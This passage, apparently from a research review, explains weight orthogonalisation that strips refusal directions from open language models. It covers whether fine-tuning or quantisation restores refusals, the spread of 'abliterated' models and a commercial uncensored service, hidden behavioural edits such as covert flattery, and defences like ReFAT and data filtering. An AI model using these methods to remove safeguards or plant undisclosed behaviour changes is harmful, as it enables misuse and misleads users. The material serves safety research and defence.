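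After reinforcement learning, the unedited models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens, down from 107.8, while the edited models' answers averaged 59.4. Most of the edited models' brevity therefore came from the edit, but comparing the edited and unedited copies after training gives an average preservation of 86%, not 103%.

The 73% figure for brevity is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report answer lengths for unedited models after supervised fine-tuning. Two of the edited Llama models gave shorter answers after this training than before it, so training on OpenOrca may have shortened their answers regardless of the edit.

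The results also don't show that reinforcement learning is less likely than supervised fine-tuning to undo an edit, because the reinforcement learning used different data, a learning rate ten times lower and fewer than half as many steps. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods.

They suggest that an edit erodes when further training rewards the opposite behaviour. This fits the averages, since OpenOrca contains some refusals and they believe it contains little that discourages brevity. It fits the result for SOLAR less well, because that model lost the entire effect of the brevity edit. A better test would vary the share of refusals in the training data, starting from none, but they used only one dataset for each kind of training.

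### The edit stays in the weights

Glass and colleagues checked the output matrices of the attention layers and MLPs and found that further training had not restored the original weights, which would have been the obvious explanation for any return of refusals.

Their vector recovery ratio measures how much of a matrix's original strength along the edited direction has returned:

vector recovery = (‖rᵀW_trained‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖) / (‖rᵀW_original‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖)

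The row rᵀW lists each input's contribution along r, and the double bars mean the length of that row. A ratio of 0 means training has restored none of the original strength, and 1 means it has restored all of it.

The ratio depends only on the row's length, so it can rise even if the original pattern hasn't returned. The reversal fraction, a second measure, is the share of the edit's change to the matrix that training has cancelled, and is used to check for that return.

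The small example matrix from earlier had the row (3, 0, −1), with a length of about 3.16. Removing the direction changes the row to (0, 0, 0). If training then changes it to (0, 0.05, 0), the vector recovery ratio is 0.05 / 3.16, or 1.6%. The reversal fraction is zero because the second input contributed nothing before the edit.

Across all 20 runs, vector recovery averaged 0.4% and never exceeded 1.9%. Training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and at most 0.79%, in SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning, when its refusals had fully returned. Vector recovery did not correlate significantly with the recovery of behaviour.

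A model can therefore start refusing again while the edit remains almost intact in its weights. Someone who inspected only the edited matrices would wrongly conclude that the model still complied with harmful requests.

It is not very surprising that the edit to the weights survived, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. It changed the matrices' output along a random direction by an average of 0.55%. Removing a direction completely changes that output by 100%, so reversing the edit would take a change nearly 200 times as large. It is more surprising that such small changes brought back the behaviour.

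### Does the model find another route?

Glass and colleagues think the model develops other mechanisms during further training that restore the behaviour and bypass the edit. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, also suggested that training creates "alternate pathways". If so, the original direction should no longer control refusal, and removing it again should have little effect. Glass and colleagues did not test this prediction or trace any new mechanism.

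Refusal might instead have returned along the same direction, driven by different inputs. The weight measures treat all inputs to a matrix equally, but a harmful request may activate some inputs much more than others. With the row (0, 0.05, 0), for example, an input of (0, 100, 0) writes 5 along r, where the original matrix would have written nothing. A tiny change to the weights can therefore have a large effect on particular requests. Training also changed the matrices about 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, which is consistent with this explanation. Measuring the trained model's component along r on harmful requests would help test it.

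Other experiments make a new route plausible. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models to find names in text, then disabled the half of their neurons most associated with place names. In one model, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. Other neurons, often in earlier layers, had taken over the concept. However, this retraining targeted the lost ability, whereas only about one in a thousand of Glass and colleagues' examples was a refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that chat models can also learn new refusal directions when training blocks the known ones.

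Refusal may return easily because the model can still recognise harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight unedited chat models. They trained linear classifiers on the original models' activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the classifiers unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated the two groups almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. If edited models also keep this information, training only has to reconnect it to refusal, which might take just a few hundred examples.

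However, a direction can keep its influence through further training. According to the post *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, an honesty direction taken from an aligned model still worked after more fine-tuning. The old refusal direction might therefore still work in Glass and colleagues' models, though this result doesn't show that it does.

### Can activations reveal what the weights do not?

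Activations may be a better guide to behaviour than the edited weights. Cao and colleagues also applied their classifiers at the last token before the model's answer, where the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank as the model became more willing to comply with harmful ones. The rank correlation was −0.87, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

Activations can also be misleading. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) compared a similar measure of separation with the behaviour of 14 models and found a correlation of only −0.546. One "uncensored" model complied with nearly all the harmful test requests, although its internal separation looked normal. For now, checking how a model behaves after training requires testing its answers.

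### Other datasets and adapters

The refusal edit that Glass and colleagues tested makes a model *less* safe, so its erosion is not evidence that safety improvements would erode too. Training on the refusals in OpenOrca might even reinforce an edit that strengthens refusals, such as ROSI. Other datasets could weaken such an edit. Cao and colleagues trained 21 adapters on the Alpaca instructions across seven unedited models, and refusals weakened in every case. Training on school-level maths problems had little effect in most models.

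The results also depend partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests the model complied with typically changed by 5 percentage points, and by as much as 26. Glass and colleagues repeated only one of their conditions, in which Qwen3 was edited to change its refusal behaviour and then trained with reinforcement learning. The model's refusal rate stayed between 13% and 16% over five runs, but results may be less consistent with supervised fine-tuning.

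Many people train small LoRA adapters instead of changing all the weights. Glass and colleagues describe full training as the worst case and expect the edit to persist in the weights under LoRA too, but they did not test this. Even if they are right about the weights, the behaviour could still change. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined edits that change facts a model has learned, using both full training and LoRA. The largest drop came from LoRA, which cut the success rate of one set of edits to Llama 2 from 93.23% to 50.45%. Glass and colleagues also did not test models larger than 14 billion parameters.

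### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. Glass and colleagues did not test whether it undoes an edit, but they suspect it could, because earlier work found that 4-bit quantisation can restore text a model had been trained to forget.

Quantising a model to 4 bits can restore text it was trained to unlearn. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traces much of this problem to rounding during training. The training software stored weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and many updates were too small to change the stored values. In the worst-affected software, 83–95% of the weights never changed. The changes that did register were mostly in weights near zero, where some 4-bit formats erased them. In one experiment, a different rounding method during training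 cut the score for verbatim recall after quantisation from 30.2 to 0.09. Weight orthogonalisation changes the weights in a single calculation rather than through many tiny updates, so it should not have this particular weakness, and its comparison with unlearning now looks weaker. Quantisation could still restore a small component along the removed direction, because it rounds every weight.

The same rounding problem might also help explain why the edits survived in Glass and colleagues' experiments. They used bfloat16 and, for supervised fine-tuning, the same learning rate as in Yuan and Yuan's main experiments, but they don't say whether their software kept a more precise copy of the weights. If it didn't, rounding may have prevented many weights from changing.

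Quantisation can affect refusals in unedited models too. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes an audit in which some quantisation methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while one common 4-bit format never changed them by more than 3. It also cites evidence that the refusal direction survives 8-bit quantisation and one 4-bit method.

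A test that uses quantised models would need to quantise the original and edited models in the same way, to separate the effects of quantisation from those of the edit. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes a pilot study that suggested removing refusals made a model express less doubt, but the original and edited models had been quantised with different software. When the researchers switched to full-precision copies, the edited Gemma model gave numerical ratings that expressed more doubt.

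## Edited models in circulation

Most edited models that people share online no longer refuse requests. They are often called "abliterated", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The word usually refers to weight orthogonalisation along the refusal direction, but some people apply it to any removal of refusals. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, uses it in this broader sense.

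### How many there are

Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of abliterated models at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

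*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked beyond tags and found more uncensored models, using machine learning to identify 11,598 among the more than 700,000 models it searched on the site. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads but only seven "likes" each.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study for the AI security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed (quantised) copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. Most copies were made by people other than the original model's creator, and three accounts produced 52% of all copies. In late 2025, a new tool let users remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

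### Why tags are a poor measure

A tag gives little information about how a model was changed. "Uncensored" describes a result, which people also achieve by fine-tuning or merging models. Among Garcia and colleagues' originals, 21% had no indication of the technique used. Keyword searches also return irrelevant models. The researchers' search returned 17,727 candidates, and GPT-5 classified 30.3% as false positives. No human checked its classifications, so the corrected figures are uncertain too.

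A tag also does not guarantee that a model will comply. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. *Guardrails Under Test* reports compliance of 89% and 100% for two models stripped of their safety training. A model could also keep its tag after further training had restored its refusals, as happened with the SOLAR model that Glass and colleagues edited.

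Use is harder still to measure, because people can run these models on their own computers, where no developer sees the requests. Garcia and colleagues searched public code for indirect evidence and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. They classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Chatbots made up 37% of the total and cybersecurity tools 16%. Dolphin was the most popular model family, used in 30% of the applications, and its developers have relied largely on fine-tuning. Counting only abliterated models would therefore miss many of the uncensored models built into software.

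Evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended a refusal-removal tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. *Guardrails Under Test* cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI was used for operational help, but that figure covers all kinds of AI tools.

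### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean it was designed for any of these. A criminal or a security researcher could use the same edited weights.

The way a developer advertises a model may strongly affect whether it is taken down. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an edited model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It was based on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another edited GLM-5.3 from the developer of the removed model stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The developer claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models marketed for cyberattacks also remained, and Hugging Face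 did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

Removing a model from the site may do little to limit its spread. The originals in Garcia and colleagues' survey had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, often under other accounts or on other sites. Garcia and colleagues argue that action against the few accounts producing most of the copies would have more effect than action against the original developers. But those accounts also copy ordinary models, and uncensored models made up only 6% of what one of the three largest released.

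### A commercial service

On 31 August 2026, Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a paid service based on an edited version of GLM-5.3. Wright (2026) covered the launch for the technology site Gizmodo in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company says that it used orthogonalisation to remove the model's refusals and that the model's reasoning, coding and ability to act as an agent "carry over unchanged".

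This claim is stronger than the research supports, because Arditi and colleagues measured small losses. According to famesystems' *Cybersecurity & Protection*, the startup cites its own benchmarks, and outsiders can't verify its statement that it did the editing itself.

Abliteration advertises the model for offensive cyber work, agent testing and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models would not generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that the company added a cheaper model in October, based on one from DeepSeek and aimed at "product owners and defenders". The release came in the same week that researchers disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used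 by roughly 70% of websites.

Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called Abliteration's product a "nightmare scenario" that would create a grey market in jailbroken versions of mainstream models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said it was alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. *Guardrails Under Test* warns about a frontier model with its safeguards removed, offered as a hosted service from a permissive jurisdiction. Abliteration provides something close to this from California.

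A provider that hosts a model has some control over its use, because it can block requests or close accounts, which nobody can do once a user has downloaded the weights. However, Abliteration advertises that it retains no inputs or outputs for its cheaper model, which would make misuse difficult to investigate.

It is less clear how much danger the edit adds to this model. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds, and *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

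*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time in tests at Anthropic. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but a US government centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and judged its cyber capabilities the strongest of any open-weight model. The unedited model was therefore already dangerous, and the edit mainly saves attackers from having to get round its refusals.

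Compliance also matters less if a model lacks the skill to do what it is asked. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of Anthropic's attempts. A small, weak model would probably succeed far less often, even if it never refused.

### Undisclosed changes of behaviour

Developers usually advertise refusal removal, because it is why people download the model, but they could hide a change of mood or personality. MopeyMule was gloomy without any visible instructions, though its developer said openly what the edit did. Someone else could publish a model as uncensored or compressed without disclosing that they had also made it flatter its users or favour one side in politics.

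None of these sources describes anyone secretly using weight orthogonalisation in this way, but the surveys above looked for missing safeguards, so they would not have found such a case.

People have hidden other kinds of tampering in shared models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. Five were malicious, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times. The largest campaign used two supposedly "uncensored" models as bait, with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. The scan also found tampered chat templates, the text that software wraps around a conversation before passing it to the model.

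A scanner that looks for hidden programs would not detect an orthogonalised weight matrix, because the matrix contains only ordinary numbers. Messenger has released a free tool for detecting altered safety training, but an edit could make a model more flattering while leaving its safety training intact.

Comparing a copy's weights with those of the published model might work better. An edited copy would differ by a rank-one change along the same direction in every edited matrix, which ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce. An openly abliterated model should show this pattern along the refusal direction, and a second edit would add another direction. Rounding in compressed copies makes the comparison harder.

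Users might have trouble noticing the change by talking to the model. They can ask an uncensored model one harmful question to see whether it still refuses, but no single question would reveal that it had become slightly more flattering. They might also attribute any odd behaviour to the edit they knew about. Someone who fine-tuned the model could pass the hidden edit on, as Glass and colleagues' results suggest, although its effect might weaken.

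With weight orthogonalisation, hidden changes to a model's tone are more plausible than hidden changes to precise content. Broad changes of tone have worked well in experiments, and Zeng and colleagues found sycophancy easy to steer with activation addition. Precise content has worked badly, as in anakin87's attempt to promote holidays in Italy. Weight orthogonalisation mainly makes cruder changes easier. Covert advertising for a particular product would probably need fine-tuning, which has long been available to anyone who wants to publish a biased model.

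Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told Michigan Public that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb. He worries that this could encourage an isolated person. This tone may not require a separate edit, since chat models are often enthusiastic already and removing refusals may leave that enthusiasm in place for requests they used to decline.

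Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted in *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models*, calls redistributed edits a supply-chain problem and argues that companies need to know where their models came from. His argument applies as much to undisclosed changes of tone as to missing safeguards.

### Rules for people who modify models

US federal policy barely addresses the editing of open models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models. The order also barred the framework from becoming a compulsory licensing system, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The capability threshold for these models is classified and depends on their skill at cyberattack and defence.

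*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the White House framework for testing AI models exempts open models. The government might review them later if their capabilities advance sharply, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

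These checks do not cover Abliteration's service because it is built on an open model. Wright notes that no other federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Laws against hacking and fraud still apply to people who use a model to commit those crimes.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, among other duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

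Weight orthogonalisation falls far below this threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, so the threshold of one third is about 2 × 10²⁴. Finding a direction and editing the weights might take 10¹⁸, less than a millionth of the threshold.

Computing power is a reasonable proxy if people change models mainly by training them at length, but an edit that uses very little of it can remove most of a model's refusals. Such an edit might increase systemic risk, which is the principle's concern, while falling far below the indicative test's threshold. However, a test that counted every edit, no matter how little computing power it used, would impose a provider's duties on hobbyists who make a model rap or give shorter answers. A rule based on an edit's effect would avoid this, but someone would have to measure that effect.

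### The case for open weights

Research on weight orthogonalisation depends on open models. Without them, outsiders could not have found the refusal direction, measured the damage from removing it or developed edits that reduce mistaken refusals. Sirisha Rambhatla, whose team found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of open models, still calls them "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. *Guardrails Under Test*, despite its warnings, also rejects the idea that developers should stop publishing weights. It points out that organisations choose open models for cost, privacy and control, and that these models let countries without a leading AI laboratory run capable systems under their own laws.

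Needless refusals are a problem for some users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused to answer harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Security researchers may need a model that will analyse an attack, and Hunter says police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist plots. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's capabilities can help defenders too.

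Supporters of open models also make a political argument. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia say that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, and that restricting them would leave the market to a few companies with closed models, as 高 reports. All three have a commercial interest in open models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, objects to a handful of companies deciding what AI may discuss, and argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

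These arguments support publishing weights more strongly than they support distributing models with every safeguard removed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of such models outweigh the risks.

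Andy Arditi, who led the research on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi wants people to be able to customise a model without removing all its safeguards, as a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions. Wang and colleagues' edit, which targeted only mistaken refusals, is an early example of this approach.

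## Defences for openly released weights

As with GLM-5.3, anyone who downloads an open model can leave out its publisher's filters. The publisher also cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month.

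The remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, and the usual one is refusal training. This mostly trains a model not to use knowledge it still has, so an edit costing a few dollars can make that knowledge available again. Strengthening the refusals, as ROSI does, also leaves the knowledge in place. A publisher can instead try to make refusals harder to remove, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Before release, it can also check how dangerous the model would be if it never refused.

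### Refusals that explain themselves

Chat models tend to refuse in a sentence or two of stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in a single direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request and then gives an ethical reason. For example, the response to a question about how to fake the sender of an email explains what email spoofing is, declines to teach it and describes the fraud it can lead to.

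The researchers fine-tuned three models on these refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They expected the richer refusals to spread the signal over many directions, so that deleting one would matter less. They then orthogonalised the weights of the original and retrained models. These are the shares of 550 harmful requests refused, in per cent, before and after that edit:

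| Model | Original training | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 |

The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Orthogonalising the retrained models lowered Llama 2 7B's score by a further 4.6 points and the smallest Qwen's by 5.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the original versions. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the models' other abilities. The 3B Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation, because orthogonalisation lowered its score by only 0.5 points after retraining and 1.6 without it.

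Their other explanation also cannot account for the result on its own. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and argue that the retrained models could still tell the two apart because the edit shrank this distance less. But in Llama 2 7B, the distance after the edit was 83.3 in the original version and 61.0 in the retrained one, and the original refused far less despite the larger distance.

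The effect of the refusals' length is also unclear, because the experiment has no control model trained on the same requests with short refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure mistaken refusals or test whether the defence survives fine-tuning. They acknowledge that users may find the explanations longer than necessary.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them, but searching for new attacks at every step is slow. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that all four kinds of jailbreak prompt they studied moved harmful requests away from the refusal direction. When they restored the usual component along that direction, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Removing the direction during training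 should therefore simulate many attacks at once, which is faster than searching for each one.

Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests, but for some of them it first subtracts the refusal vector d from the activations. Since d is the difference between two averages, the subtraction has a simple effect:

(average on harmful requests) − d = average on harmless requests

A typical harmful request now looks harmless along the refusal direction, and the model has to learn to refuse it from other signs. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the researchers recomputed it every four training steps. They used 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, plus 150 that only sounded risky, to discourage mistaken refusals.

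They tested the finished models on 400 harmful requests, with the component along the refusal direction set to its harmless average. These are the shares of harmful answers, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The ReFAT version of Llama gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time even without any intervention, so losing the refusal direction made little difference. Ordinary refusal training barely changed Llama's rate of harmful answers but halved Gemma's. Some of the benefit of longer refusals might likewise have come from the extra refusal training rather than the length.

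ReFAT made the models only slightly less helpful. MMLU scores changed by less than a point, and ratings of conversation quality fell by between 0.07 and 0.26 on a ten-point scale. Llama and Gemma answered about as many harmless requests that sound harmful as before, while Mistral's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same as with ordinary refusal training. ReFAT needs about 50% more runs of the model than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas an older adversarial training method needs over 2,500 times as many.

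Some jailbreaks still worked, and Yu and colleagues recommend computing the direction from a wider variety of instructions. They also removed the direction from activations while the model ran, not from the weights. Proud and Fram (2026) have since tested a similar defence against weight edits in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, using Qwen3 8B models trained to refuse harmless questions about film directors. After the edit, models with this defence still refused 89–99.9% of the questions, while those with ordinary refusal training refused none.

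*Beyond Surface Alignment* extends the idea by removing the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It reports that this cut the success of six kinds of attack by about 95% across four model families.

### Does resistance carry over to fine-tuning?

All six film-director models, with and without the adversarial training, had largely stopped refusing after the smallest amount of fine-tuning that Proud and Fram tested. A smaller amount might have revealed a difference, but protecting the models against the edit clearly did little to protect them against ordinary fine-tuning.

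A larger comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including ReFAT. *TamperBench* scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful, and counted only tampering after which a model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

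One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model was much less useful even before anyone tampered with it, scoring 0.18 on the knowledge test compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some defences did better against a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With well-chosen settings, Booster reduced Qwen3 8B's score in that test from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might help a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples, even if they wouldn't stop somebody determined to remove the safeguards.

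*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested safeguards that other researchers had built to resist fine-tuning. Simpler, well-known methods raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Developers usually choose which attacks to test their own defences against, which makes their results hard to compare. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, includes a table of the attacks that each earlier paper tested its defence against. Independent tests can be much less favourable. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes a quick edit meant to disrupt the usual methods of finding the refusal direction. Proud and Fram made 12 models with this defence, five of which passed their initial checks. Each of the five refused at least 98.6% of test questions before a directional edit and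 at most 3.1% afterwards.

### Unwilling or unable

Refusals stop a model from giving harmful answers but do not remove its ability to produce them. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals gets a model that complies with the request but still lacks the knowledge to fulfil it.

A model that refuses to answer a question can look like one that doesn't know the answer. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3 8B to refuse questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?", and they refused all 159. But the models had kept nearly all of their geographical knowledge. When the researchers gave them lists of possible answers that included the right one, they identified it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

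Removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult. Proud and Fram also tried to remove the ability to program in Perl while preserving other programming languages and general text. Editing a single layer met their limits on side effects in all five runs, but a little retraining then restored at least half of the lost performance every time. Editing more layers met the limits in at most two out of five runs. Proud and Fram conclude that such removal cannot by itself support a safety case for open weights.

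These tests used harmless topics and models of at most 8 billion parameters, but their results are consistent with other research. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best have lasted only several hundred steps in other researchers' tests.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data has produced stronger results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents. The stricter version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training stage, while the other dropped only the flagged documents that a small classifier selected. Filtering took less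 than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, scoring near chance in one of the two test formats. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the other defences the researchers tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it soon undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

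O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms and suggest that collecting good training data would be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. Their models were also small and weak, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of dangerous knowledge.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it has never learned if somebody supplies it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them less successful, and the two defences together were stronger than either alone, but no combination resisted every attack.

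Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with those of other groups, which had filtered out toxic or generally harmful text without making their models consistently safer. Their explanation is that precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness and compliance don't depend on any particular knowledge. On this view, filtering could keep a model from learning virology but couldn't ensure that it refuses to write a threatening letter.

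Cyberattacks are a harder case because finding a weakness to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Filtering might therefore do little about models such as GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills are the main worry. Casper and colleagues also report that one attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, was ineffective, so the details of the method matter.

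A publisher has to decide what to filter before training, which is expensive to repeat if the choice proves wrong. Newer methods try to make this more flexible:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that this works without perfect labels and without making the model harder to align.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines what a model learns about a subject to a dedicated set of weights, which the developer can then delete. When it removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this gave a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept than filtering did.
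- *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses separate modules to produce several versions of a model from one training run, each lacking different abilities, with results close to those of filtering.

The developer would have to delete the dedicated weights before an open release. Switching them off would not be enough, since anyone with the file could switch them back on.

### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

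If users can remove refusals, a test of the released model with its refusals intact is poor evidence of the worst that people could do with it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured dangerous capabilities in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards. The difference grew with model size, so tests with refusals in place understated the risk more for larger models. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning could reduce the quality of the answers, but removing the refusal direction did not.

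Publishers can use weight orthogonalisation as a test. The developers of Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, make an abliterated version of every release candidate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says they evaluate these versions themselves and give outside evaluators access.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level. The results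 contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Testing an abliterated copy shows what a model can already do when it stops refusing, while OpenAI's method also estimates what further training could add. OpenAI's method is more demanding, and its results depend on the tester's skill and budget. Both methods' results apply only to the time of testing, and the weights will still be in circulation when people have better tools and data.

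### Staged release and checking copies

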